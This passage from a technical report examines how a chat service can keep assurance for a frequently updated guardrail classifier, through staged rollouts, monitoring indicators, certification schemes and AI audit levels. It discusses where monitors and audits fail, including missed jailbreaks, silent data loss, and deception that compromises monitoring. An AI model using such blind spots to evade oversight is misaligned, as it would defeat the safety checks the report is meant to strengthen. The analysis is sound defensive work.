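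During the rollout, two guardrails are in use and C2 has to hold for both, so the test gate has to come before the rollout.

How much traffic does a 1% rollout need? Suppose the service handles a million requests a week and the guardrail normally fails with an error on 0.1% of them. The company wants to notice if version 4.5 doubles that rate. In 10,000 requests it would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If it stops the rollout at the 16th error, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives these probabilities:

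- If the error rate is unchanged, the chance of 16 or more errors is about 4.9%, so false alarms are rare.
- If the error rate has doubled, the chance of 16 or more is about 84%.

A 1% rollout therefore needs a million requests to give the new version 10,000 of them, which takes this service a whole week. The company can stop the rollout as soon as the 16th error occurs, without waiting for the week to end. If 5% of the new version's requests fail, that will take about 320 requests, or a little over five hours.

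Missed harmful requests are much harder to detect. If 10,000 of the million weekly requests are harmful, the 1% group gets only 100 of them a week. Noticing that the miss rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% would take 10,000 harmful requests, or 100 weeks. Somebody would also have to recognise every miss. So a staged rollout can support claims about errors, delays and refusals, but evidence for C2 has to come from the gate.

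A practical plan is one day at 1%, to catch disasters, then a day at 10%. If errors are counted across both days, the total reaches 10,000 requests about 14 hours into the second day. Three days of waiting, one of testing and two of shadow running come before this, so version 4.5 reaches everyone after eight days. By then the vendor has published version 4.6, so a company that handles one update at a time would adopt roughly every second release.

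### Rolling back

After full release, the company keeps version 4.4 ready in case a problem appears. Rolling back is simple only if the rest of the system has stayed the same. Suppose the company introduced policy file 42 along with guardrail 4.5, and then rolls back only the guardrail. The service now runs guardrail 4.4 with policy file 42, a combination nobody has tested. The approved list should therefore record combinations of versions, and a rollback should restore a whole combination.

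Rolling back also brings back the weaknesses the new version fixed. If version 4.5 fails once in every 500 requests but blocks a jailbreak that is spreading, the company may do better to keep it and tolerate the errors, since under C4 each error leads to a refusal. It helps to decide in advance which other faults trigger an automatic rollback, because people tend to argue about this during an outage.

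### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Both companies tested their software releases carefully but had major failures because another type of update didn't go through the same checks.

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security product for computers. It updates the program itself, called the sensor, and separately sends out content files with patterns for recognising new attacks, much as a company might update a guardrail and its policy file separately. On 19 July 2024, a content file crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024) explains how this happened:

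1. In February, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The test files and the first few content files had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "match anything", so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.
3. On 19 July, a new content file put a real pattern in that field.
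4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the same mismatch from the side of the sensor, which expected 20 fields but received an update with 21.

CrowdStrike had checked the file before sending it out, but its checking program relied on the template's definition, so it also assumed 21 values. The chat service's script for C3 would have a similar weakness if the company didn't also query the router. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had the wildcard in the 21st field. It now tests every field with a real pattern, and each new set of patterns before release.

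The analysis also concludes that CrowdStrike should have released the content in stages. New content now goes to a small "canary" group first and then to larger groups, with a wait after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to receive it. A canary group would probably have revealed the July fault within minutes, because a crashed computer is much easier to notice than a doubled error rate.

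CrowdStrike also puts each new Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, using the content files available at the time, so the tests of February's sensor could not have included a file that CrowdStrike wrote in July.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had two similar outages in late 2025. In the first, on 18 November, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in a file used by the company's bot detector. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the detector's model uses, and the software could load at most 200. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the faulty file exceeded that limit and spread across the whole network.

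The company was running two generations of its traffic software, which failed differently. The newer one returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so ordinary visitors looked like bots to customers who blocked on that score. The chat service uses the opposite scale, with high scores for harmful requests. If a similar fault made its guardrail score every message zero, the router would let everything through and record a normal verdict each time. C4 would still pass a test that only cut the connection to the guardrail.

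Automated tests detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers first saw errors, but most traffic didn't recover until 14:30. The system created a new file every five minutes, and at first some files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside systems, happened to go down too. They eventually restored an earlier file.

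The second outage, on 5 December, began with an urgent security fix. The company was rolling out the fix gradually when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the tool ran trial rules on live traffic before their public release, much like a shadow run. The engineers switched it off through a separate system that changes settings across the whole network within seconds. The off switch had worked in past incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule, and doing so triggered a years-old bug. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

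Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the outages all involved configuration changes, which went everywhere at once. The company's software releases went to employees first, then to free customers and then to everyone else, with automatic rollback if anything looked wrong. Because some changes can bypass a staged rollout in this way, the chat service's evidence for the test gate includes a list of every route by which a change can reach the servers. If the guardrail goes through every stage but an administrator can replace the policy file in seconds, the claim about the gate is false.

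By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that applies the same stages to configuration. The company also changed its software to keep using the last good file when it can't read a new one. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". The software fails open or closed, depending on the product, only if no good file exists.

Failing stale would suit the chat service's policy file, as long as the case still covers the old file. If there is no old file, Cloudflare chooses to fail open for bot detection, because it considers downtime worse than unfiltered traffic. C4 commits the chat service to the opposite, so without an old file it would have to refuse requests.

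### An emergency path

Eight days is too long to wait while a working jailbreak spreads. PyPI notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. The chat service needs a similar exception for its whole release process, with lighter checks before an urgent release and a deadline for completing the remaining checks afterwards.

Suppose people are using a jailbreak 500 times a week and the vendor publishes version 4.5.1 to block it. The emergency path could look like this:

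1. Two people approve the exception, and record the reason and the checks they are postponing.
2. They confirm with the vendor, through a separate channel, that the release is genuine, since attackers could also call a malicious package an urgent fix.
3. Engineers test version 4.5.1 on variations of the jailbreak and on 299 other harmful requests, and repeat the outage test for C4.
4. The new version goes to 10% of users for an hour and then to everyone.
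5. The company finishes the full test within 72 hours. If it misses the deadline or the version fails, it goes back to version 4.5 and adds a crude filter for the jailbreak's wording.

The 299 requests, with no misses, support a miss rate of at most 1%. That is ten times the limit in C2 but enough for this decision, because the new version would miss up to 100 of the week's 10,000 ordinary harmful requests, while the old one misses about 10 of those and all 500 uses of the jailbreak. Until the full test is complete, the case should list C2 as unsupported. A new release during the 72 hours shouldn't restart that period, or a company with weekly updates could stay in emergency mode for months.

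Engineers also have to be able to use the emergency path during an emergency. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. The company has since set up backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed it with more than 200 people. The chat service could hold a much smaller drill, in which engineers try the off switch on every type of rule.

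### Indicators tied to claims

Monitoring after release can show whether the claims in the case still hold. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles, requires safety performance indicators (third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes these indicators as a way to link a safety case with information from the running system.

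*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs repair. A number that has no threshold, or no connection to a claim, is just an ordinary performance metric. The chat service could use these indicators:

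| Claim | Measurement | Threshold for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Calls to the model with no matching guardrail verdict | One |
| C2 | Misses confirmed through user reports and spot checks | 16 in a week |
| C3 | Difference between the approved policy file and the rules in force | Any |
| C4 | Requests that the model answered after a check failed | One |

C2 has a higher threshold because it allows some misses. The 2021 definition illustrates this with a vehicle fleet allowed one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the fleet has exceeded that rate, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history. With 10,000 harmful requests a week, a guardrail exactly at C2's limit would miss 10 on average, and 16 or more in only about one week in 20.

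This indicator can undermine C2 but hardly support it. Most misses will go unreported, so a week with no confirmed misses is weak evidence that there were none. Spot checks don't help much, because at the limit the allowed traffic contains about one harmful request in 99,000, and a person who spent five seconds on each message would need about 137 hours to find one.

Fixed probes can catch changes that nobody announces. Every day the company sends the guardrail the same 200 requests, including some close to the blocking threshold, and compares the scores with earlier ones. If the vendor has retrained the model, many scores will shift slightly even if every verdict stays the same. Some guardrails give slightly different scores each time, so the company first has to repeat the probes on an unchanged version to measure the normal variation. The company uses the probes to decide when to run a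 proper test. They are a poor measure of the miss rate because the vendor may have trained on them.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) suggests the simpler check of repeatedly asking the provider's system which model version it is running. This takes almost no effort, but finds only the changes the provider reports.

### Testing the monitor

A monitor can be wrong, so an assurance case that relies on one needs evidence of how quickly the monitor detects real problems and how often it raises false alarms.

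*Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare tests the monitor that controls its software releases. The monitor watches signals such as the share of requests over ten minutes that end in an error, and reverses a release if they get worse. Engineers backtest the monitor by replaying data from past incidents and measuring how long it would have taken to react. The chat service could do the same with its own incidents, but it will have few at first, and a replay can't cover a type of failure that has never happened. To fill these gaps, it can add artificial incidents, such as a guardrail that gives every message a score of zero.

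False alarms matter because people learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. If each of four indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm every day, the company will get about 73 a year. In a more extreme example, Narayanan and Nagaraj monitored the written reasoning of AI agents for changes in a simulation of 17 agents. A common way of setting the alarm threshold flagged roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. This method set the threshold on samples of a different size from those in the live comparison. When they calibrated the monitor with the calculation it used in operation, it flagged only the agents whose reasoning had changed.

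The monitor can also stop receiving data. If the router stops writing logs, the indicators for C1 and C4 will both show zero, as they would if nothing had gone wrong. The company should make missing data trigger an alarm, and cut off the logs from time to time to test it.

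## How other industries certify products that keep changing

So far the chat service has judged its own updates. If an outside body certified its safeguards, the company would also need to know which updates it could release alone and which needed a new review. Makers of smart cards, medical software, cars and cloud services already work under such rules, and three updates to the guardrail show how differently those rules treat change:

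- **The fix.** The guardrail has been treating replies it can't read as passes. The vendor corrects this, and the guardrail now returns an error.
- **The retraining.** The vendor retrains the classifier on new jailbreaks. The interface stays the same.
- **The new list.** The fourth edition of the harm list adds a thirteenth harm.

None of these schemes was written for guardrails, so applying them takes some interpretation. We assume that the certifier approved the 0.1% limit on misses and the list of 12 harms.

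### Certify one version, then judge each change

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and payment terminals. An independent laboratory tests a product against a written set of security claims, and an authority issues a certificate for the version tested. Without further rules, customers who installed the first patch would be running an uncertified product.

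CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that maintains the standard, explains how to avoid repeating the whole evaluation:

1. The developer changes the product and tests it.
2. The developer writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change, lists the evidence it affects and concludes what it does to the assurance.
3. The authority reads the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major.
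4. If they are minor, the authority lists the new version under the existing certificate and publishes a short maintenance report. A laboratory gets involved only if the developer has changed how it builds or delivers the product.
5. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the new version, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

The amount of changed code doesn't determine whether a change is major or minor. CCDB points out that a widespread change may not affect the assurance, while a tiny one may undermine it. Replacing the hardware underneath the certified part is usually a minor change if the interface stays the same. A change to the claimed security functions is major, and a bug fix can be either major or minor.

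The EU runs its own scheme based on Common Criteria, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a minor change as one that "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate and a major change as one that "may adversely impact" it. Because of the word "may", a developer who can't tell whether retraining has made a neural network worse has, on a plain reading, made a major change.

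The regulation's introduction also gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. The fix should make the product safer, but the vulnerability means that the original evaluation missed something, so somebody should probably check that the fix is complete.

Waiting for that check could leave customers exposed. The scheme's rules, as consolidated by the European Commission (2025), therefore let a maker have its patch process certified along with the product. The maker can then release some patches first and has five working days to take the next step:

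| Patch | Step within five working days |
|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the certified part | Report it to the certification body; the certificate stays the same |
| Makes a minor change that the maker described in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, which can run while customers install the patch |

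If fixing a less serious vulnerability requires a major change, the maker can't use this shortcut and has to go through the ordinary review of the certificate. It may therefore have to wait to fix a moderate flaw even though it could fix a critical one immediately. The five-day deadline applies only to the maker, and the rules on patches and changes set no deadline for the laboratory or the certification body to finish.

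Common Criteria also deals with small changes that add up. The CCDB treats a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is large. Japan's certification body, IPA, tells developers who repeat the maintenance process to check the total change since the original certified version as well as the latest change. This is the same remedy as comparing every guardrail with version 4.2.

The 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for up to two years after certification. A later edition, CCDB's *保証継続* (2024, translated by IPA), allows it until the certificate expires. At least in Japan, an approved change doesn't change the expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

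A larger gap, which both editions acknowledge, is that maintenance considers changes to the product but not new ways of attacking it. For those, the certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks. Under the 2021 rules, a product that did worse than before could keep its certificate if its sponsor published the result. Under the EU's stricter 2025 regulation, the certification body is expected to withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

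A failure discovered in 2017 shows why re-assessment matters. Researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues announced that a code library on certified Infineon security chips generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. An impact analysis of recent changes would not have revealed the fault, because it had been in the library for years.

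For the chat service, the fix would be major if attackers could trigger the fault, such as by sending very long messages. Otherwise it could be minor. The new list is a major change because it alters a claimed function. The retraining is major too, unless the company leaves the classifier out of the certified product. It could certify only the gate, the short program that refuses any request without a verdict. The certifier would then have little or nothing to review after retraining, but the certificate would support only C1 and C4, and customers would learn nothing from it about the miss rate.

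### Approve changes in advance

A medical device maker must normally file a new submission with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve some of those changes before the maker builds them. The EU AI Act has a similar provision.

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended modifications, the second sets out how the maker will develop, validate and release them, and the third assesses their impact. The second part is the closest to a test gate, and it covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

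Imvaria's Fibresolve is one authorised device with a plan. It analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data, and add non-image inputs as long as it keeps the original inputs. For each type of change, the plan gives a reason, a test, and the expected benefits and risks. A new version must perform no worse than the previous one, and Imvaria must use the same statistical standards as for the original device.

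Imvaria must make a new submission if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or changes what the device is for. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that such plans don't give blanket permission for a device to learn on its own, serve new purposes or use any model its maker chooses.

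The FDA received Imvaria's submission on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later (FDA, 2025). A guardrail with weekly releases would have gone through 18 versions in that time. But the company waits only once, and can then release any version that fits the plan.

Imvaria has since used the plan. Version 1 of Fibresolve analysed only scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 recognised 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 recognised 34. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of all cases.

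Version 2 had to be "non-inferior", meaning that the data had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more in the share of sick patients it recognised, and in the share of healthy ones. It passed both tests comfortably. This is the maker's own account, as Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. The paper describes the plan as part of the device's original authorisation, but FDA's records show that the agency cleared the plan in November 2025.

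Ten points is a generous margin for a device that recognises only about 41% of cases to begin with. A separate, stricter standard requires each version to show that it recognises more than 30% of sick patients. With 83 such patients and the usual 5% risk of error, a version needs to recognise at least 33 of them. Version 1 recognised 34, so a successor could recognise at most one fewer.

The chat service should copy the fixed standard but not the margin, because adding ten percentage points to a miss rate of 0.1% would permit a guardrail that missed about one harmful request in ten. Fibresolve's 5% risk of error per test is also too high for weekly retraining, so a plan for the guardrail would have to limit the total risk of error over the year.

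*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one of these plans. Just over half of those 28 were in radiology. The share may well have risen since, because FDA finalised its guidance only in December of that year. Some makers may also find it hard to describe their next model in enough detail to get it approved.

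Under a plan like Fibresolve's, the chat service could release the retrained version without a new submission if it passed the agreed tests. The fix isn't a planned modification, but FDA's separate guidance on software changes generally lets makers document a fix instead of filing a new submission if it only returns the device to its cleared specification. The new list would need a submission because detecting a thirteenth harm is a new task, much as detecting a second lung disease would be for Fibresolve.

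### Certify the process that produces updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for cars and other vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The certificate lasts at most three years.

To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can identify the software on every vehicle, work out which vehicles an update suits, and check whether the update is compatible with those vehicles' other systems. Before each release, it must also determine whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, and record the answer. The vehicle must meet separate requirements, such as going back to the previous version or entering a safe state if an update fails.

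The manufacturer can therefore update a music player without asking the approval authority. If an update affects approved characteristics, such as the steering, the manufacturer must submit it to the authority. The authority can decide that the existing approval still holds, or ask for further tests and extend the approval. How long this takes depends mostly on the tests. The regulation also introduces an identification number for the software behind an approval. The manufacturer must change this number whenever an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so that an inspector can compare the number in the car with the one on file.

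Since July 2024, the EU has required these approvals for all new vehicles. As with process claims generally, the approvals don't guarantee that each update is good. In 2025 Volvo, which needs the certificate to sell its cars in Europe, recalled some hybrid and electric cars in the United States because a software update could leave them without working brakes after a long descent. A good update process does, however, help a maker send out the correction quickly.

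The US Defense Department applies a similar idea to its own software. Normally a senior official reviews a system's cybersecurity and authorises it for a fixed period, often three years. In February 2022, a department memo introduced the continuous authorization to operate, which has no expiry date. To get one, a team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved, secure pipeline.

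The team can then release new versions through that pipeline as often as it likes. The official keeps watching the monitoring data and can withdraw the authorisation if the risk becomes unacceptable. A change that goes beyond what the official agreed to, such as connecting the system to a much more sensitive network, would need a new decision.

Under the vehicle rules, the company could probably release the guardrail fix after recording why it restores approved behaviour. The retraining affects an approved limit, so the company would have to notify the authority, which might accept the company's test or ask for another. The new list would need an extension of the approval. Under a continuous authorization, the company could release all three changes through the pipeline, though the official might want to discuss the new list if it changed the risks.

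The authorisation is about cybersecurity, so it is a weaker model for weekly releases than it first appears. A retrained guardrail could miss five times as many harmful requests without any security control detecting a problem. The Defense Department can reasonably rely on monitoring to find an unpatched server, but live monitoring provides little support for C2.

### Give notice according to the type of change

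FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies. Its older process required a provider to get approval before making a significant change. The Significant Change Notification rules that it published in 2025 replaced most of those approvals with notices:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patching | Nothing beyond its normal procedures |
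| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without sending customers' data anywhere new | Notify customers within ten business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that uses customers' data in a different way | Share initial plans 30 business days ahead and final plans ten business days ahead, then report afterwards |
| Impact categorisation | Starting to handle more sensitive categories of data | Get approval in advance |

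Thirty business days is six weeks, enough time for a weekly product to ship six releases. In an emergency, providers can skip the advance notice but have to supply the paperwork and complete the assessment later, much like in the chat service's emergency path.

The provider decides which type a change belongs to, so it can move quickly. But a provider that wants to avoid a six-week wait has a reason to call a change adaptive. Customers can object only after they see the notice, and they get no notice if the provider calls the change routine.

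The fix would be routine. The retraining looks adaptive, since it changes an existing component without adding a new service. It would probably become transformative if the vendor began to train on agencies' messages, because that is a new use of their data. The new list is harder to classify. FedRAMP is mainly meant to protect federal information, and adding a thirteenth harm to the list hardly affects that, so a provider could justify calling the change adaptive. But an agency that relied on the old list might prefer to be told before the change.

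### Where the answers differ

With the five sets of rules side by side, the retraining produces the widest disagreement:

| Scheme | The fix | The retraining | The new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EU version | Major if attackers could exploit the fault; a critical patch can go out during re-evaluation | Major: re-evaluation and a new certificate | Major: re-evaluation and a new certificate |
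| FDA plan like Fibresolve's | Company documents it and releases it | Company releases it if it passes the agreed tests | New submission |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Company records its reasons and releases it | Authority decides whether the approval still holds | Extension of the approval |
| Continuous authorization | Release through the pipeline | Release through the pipeline | Release, perhaps after talking to the official |
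| FedRAMP's 2025 rules | No notice | Notice within ten business days afterwards | Probably notice afterwards |

Much of this disagreement comes from what each scheme protects. Common Criteria certifies that a particular product resists attack, so a new classifier puts the certificate in doubt. FedRAMP is meant to show agencies what happens to their data, and retraining may not affect that.

Of the five, only the FDA treats the retraining more leniently than the new list because of a prior agreement. That seems right for a guardrail, since the company knows that retraining will happen and can write a test for it months in advance, which it can't do for a harm that nobody has defined yet.

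The fix is the easiest change to release almost everywhere, perhaps too easy. C4 may have been false before the fix, as with the parsing fault in NeMo Guardrails, and customers wouldn't learn that from an FDA-style note alone that the product again meets its specification. The EU considers fixing an exploitable vulnerability a major change, which at least brings the old evidence back under review.

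### Assumptions that don't suit guardrails

These schemes were developed for products whose makers mostly control what is inside them. Imvaria trains its own model, keeps it fixed between releases and decides when to replace it. The chat service buys its guardrail, so it can't promise a regulator which data the vendor will use to train the next version. The service also can't use its update process to assess updates the vendor makes on its own servers without announcing them.

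The guardrail vendor could hold the certificate or the plan instead. Common Criteria sets a precedent with composite evaluation, in which a laboratory assessing a smart card reuses the results from the separately certified chip it runs on. But a chip's design stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a guardrail can be retrained. The vendor's general test would also cover the vendor's own list of harms, and its customers would have different thresholds, languages and policy files. The company would still need to test the guardrail in its own setup and get the vendor's written promise to announce every retraining.

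Guardrails face a different problem because attackers try to fool them. The 300 patients in the Fibresolve study came from a collection that registries and trials built between 2005 and 2018. Medical practice and scanners change over such a period, but patients don't try to fool the classifier. A set of jailbreaks from 2018 would be useless today, and one from last spring may be nearly useless too. A change plan for a guardrail therefore has to require new attacks in each test, which means neither the company nor the regulator can know in advance exactly what the test will contain.

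Common Criteria puts more emphasis on attackers than the medical rules do, but its timing relies on new attacks taking a while to find. Re-assessment involves an application, laboratory work and a report. That may be fast enough for a smart card, where an attack can require expensive equipment and months of skilled work, but somebody can find a jailbreak in an afternoon and post it the same evening.

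The schemes also rely on makers to judge their own changes honestly. CCDB lists an "appropriate level of trust" in the developer among its assumptions, and a minor change may reach customers without any independent test. This reliance works better when a mistake eventually becomes obvious, as it does when brakes fail. Most of a guardrail's misses go unreported, so a company that wrongly classified a retraining as minor might never find out.

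A certifier who wanted to cover the chat service would probably do best to combine several of these rules. The certifier would approve a retraining plan in advance, with a fixed limit on misses and fresh attacks in every test. The vendor could release urgent fixes first and have them reviewed within days, as under the EU's patch rules. The certifier would also draw some of the test requests itself and keep them from the vendor, which none of the five schemes requires for a routine update. Someone would have to pay for those requests every week, and they could easily cost more than the original certificate.

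## What AI audits, certificates and laws can say about changing safeguards

No existing certificate works quite like that. Suppose a large customer asks the chat service in November for outside proof that its safeguards work. An auditor could offer a statement about one date, a period, or a condition that holds until something on a list changes:

| Statement covers | Example | After the company installs a retrained guardrail |
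|---|---|---|
| A date | On 7 October the service ran guardrail 4.2 with a threshold of 0.80 | Still true, but about old software |
| A period | From April to September, every release the auditor sampled had passed the test gate | Still true, and some reason to expect that the gate worked this time too |
| A condition | The October test supports C2 until the vendor retrains the guardrail, the threshold rises or the harm list changes | Lapses at once |

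The conditional statement is the most useful to a customer, who can find out whether it still applies. It also takes the most work, because somebody has to notice each listed change and tell everyone who relies on the statement. The statement would no longer be reliable if the vendor made an unannounced update, or if someone made a change that nobody had thought to list, such as letting users attach images.

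### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a service company protects its systems and customers' data. American business customers routinely ask for one. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The criteria include change management, so the auditor checks whether the company tested and approved changes before putting them into service.

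A Type 2 report could therefore be decent evidence for the chat service's claim about its test gate. But auditors often check only a sample. At October's rate of seven version changes a month, the company would make 84 a year. If one of them bypassed the gate and the auditor picked 25 at random, the chance of finding it would be 25/84, or about 30%. A script that compared all 84 with the gate's records would find it, provided the bypass left a trace.

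The auditor also largely accepts the controls as the company designed them. If the gate tested each new guardrail on only 50 harmful requests, the auditor could truthfully report that the gate ran before every release, even though 50 requests are too few to show a miss rate of 0.1%.

A SOC 2 report has no formal expiry date, but customers usually want a new one every year. Between reports, companies often supply a "bridge letter", written by their managers rather than the auditor, stating that their controls haven't changed in any important way. If a service has replaced its guardrail several times since the report, the letter might be accurate about the release process but give the customer no evidence about the current guardrail.

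ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments by which an organisation governs its use of AI. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body audits part of the system at least once a year (a surveillance audit) and the full system before the certificate expires (a recertification audit). The standard requires the organisation to repeat its risk assessment when it proposes a significant change, so an auditor can ask to see those assessments.

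This certificate covers a process over time, as long as the organisation keeps following it. Up to 52 guardrail versions could appear between two visits without affecting the certificate, and none of them would need a low miss rate.

AIUC-1 is closer to what the customer wants, because it includes tests of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insurance for AI agents, developed the standard. A certificate lasts 12 months, and testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months. So the customer gets dated test results for the product, along with a review of the company's practices.

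Even a quarterly test covers only one of the six or seven guardrail versions the chat service uses each quarter, since the service adopts roughly every second weekly release. If a bad version stays in use for two of the 13 weeks, a test on a random day has about a 15% chance of covering it. Quarterly testing is better at finding weaknesses that persist across versions.

### Matching the audit to the speed of change

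Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits whose conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop holding. They wrote the proposal for frontier AI companies, whose models are at most a year behind the best available, but the approach to timing would also suit a smaller company. They recommend checking each part of a company about as often as it changes:

| What changes | When to check it | Example from the chat service |
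|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release gates, security practices | A deep assessment once or twice a year | Whether the test gate stops a deliberately weakened guardrail |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | A review after each event | A retrained guardrail, or a jailbreak that got through |
| Software behaviour, configuration, how people use the product | Continuous automated monitoring | The blocking threshold and the rules in force |

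Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviewed the change. This resembles the expiry of evidence in a company's own assurance case, except that customers could see the flag or downgrade.

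Applying the rule strictly would make the chat service's certificate nearly useless, because the company installs a retrained guardrail about every two weeks. If every retraining counted as material and each review took a week, the certificate would be downgraded about half the time, and customers would probably start to ignore it. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. An auditor could also agree on a test in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans, and let any version that passes keep the certificate.

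### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how far the auditor relies on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and estimate their costs, with "very high uncertainty":

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of the system through its programming interface, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
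| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; internal documents, interviews, more access to the system, some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, extensive monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, including checks on computer hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

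Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The chat service's guardrail changes every two weeks, so an AAL-1 audit could easily take longer than a single version stayed in use. They accept that conclusions at this level have "a short half-life". The auditor could still learn something lasting by testing the service with and without the safety classifiers, which would give an idea of how much protection comes from the guardrail and how much from the model itself.

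AAL-2 adds a check that the system under examination is the one the company deploys, which matters a lot for changing software. The auditor can do this by, for instance, comparing statistical signatures of the models' behaviour. The auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests. An example conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the internal evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release gate "for this deployment", so a customer would still have to ask about the next one.

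Certificates that downgrade automatically appear only at AAL-3, which the paper does not consider feasible yet. In January it estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027, and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. So the feature that best suits changing safeguards requires a kind of audit that nobody could yet perform for frontier companies. The task is much easier for the chat service, since a program could compare a few fingerprints and mark a certificate as out of date. That wouldn't reach AAL-3, because the auditor would still have to trust the company to include everything in the fingerprints.

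### Why continuous monitoring is hard

There's no agreement on which changes should require a new certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding whether an error is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues report that AI auditors have no equivalent, such as a threshold for how much a model's capabilities must change before the change matters. AI companies also update their products much more often than most regulated industries do, and a model's behaviour can change gradually.

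A small change can also have a large effect. Someone can disable a safety feature in a moment, and to rule that out, an auditor needs evidence that nobody did so at any time on any relevant system. A complete log would help, but it may contain trade secrets or information that attackers could use, so the company has good reasons to withhold details the auditor needs.

Some technical remedies exist on a small scale. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its software is true without revealing the software. Such proofs could let customers confirm that a guardrail hadn't changed, but they still need too much computing power for wide use. In a pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations that protected both sides' secrets, though only on small systems outside production.

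The simplest alternative is to put auditors inside the company permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the most important banks. That might suit a company training the most capable models, but a full-time auditor would be hard to justify for four claims about a chat service.

Even perfect monitoring of the software wouldn't detect new jailbreaks, so C2 would still need fresh tests.

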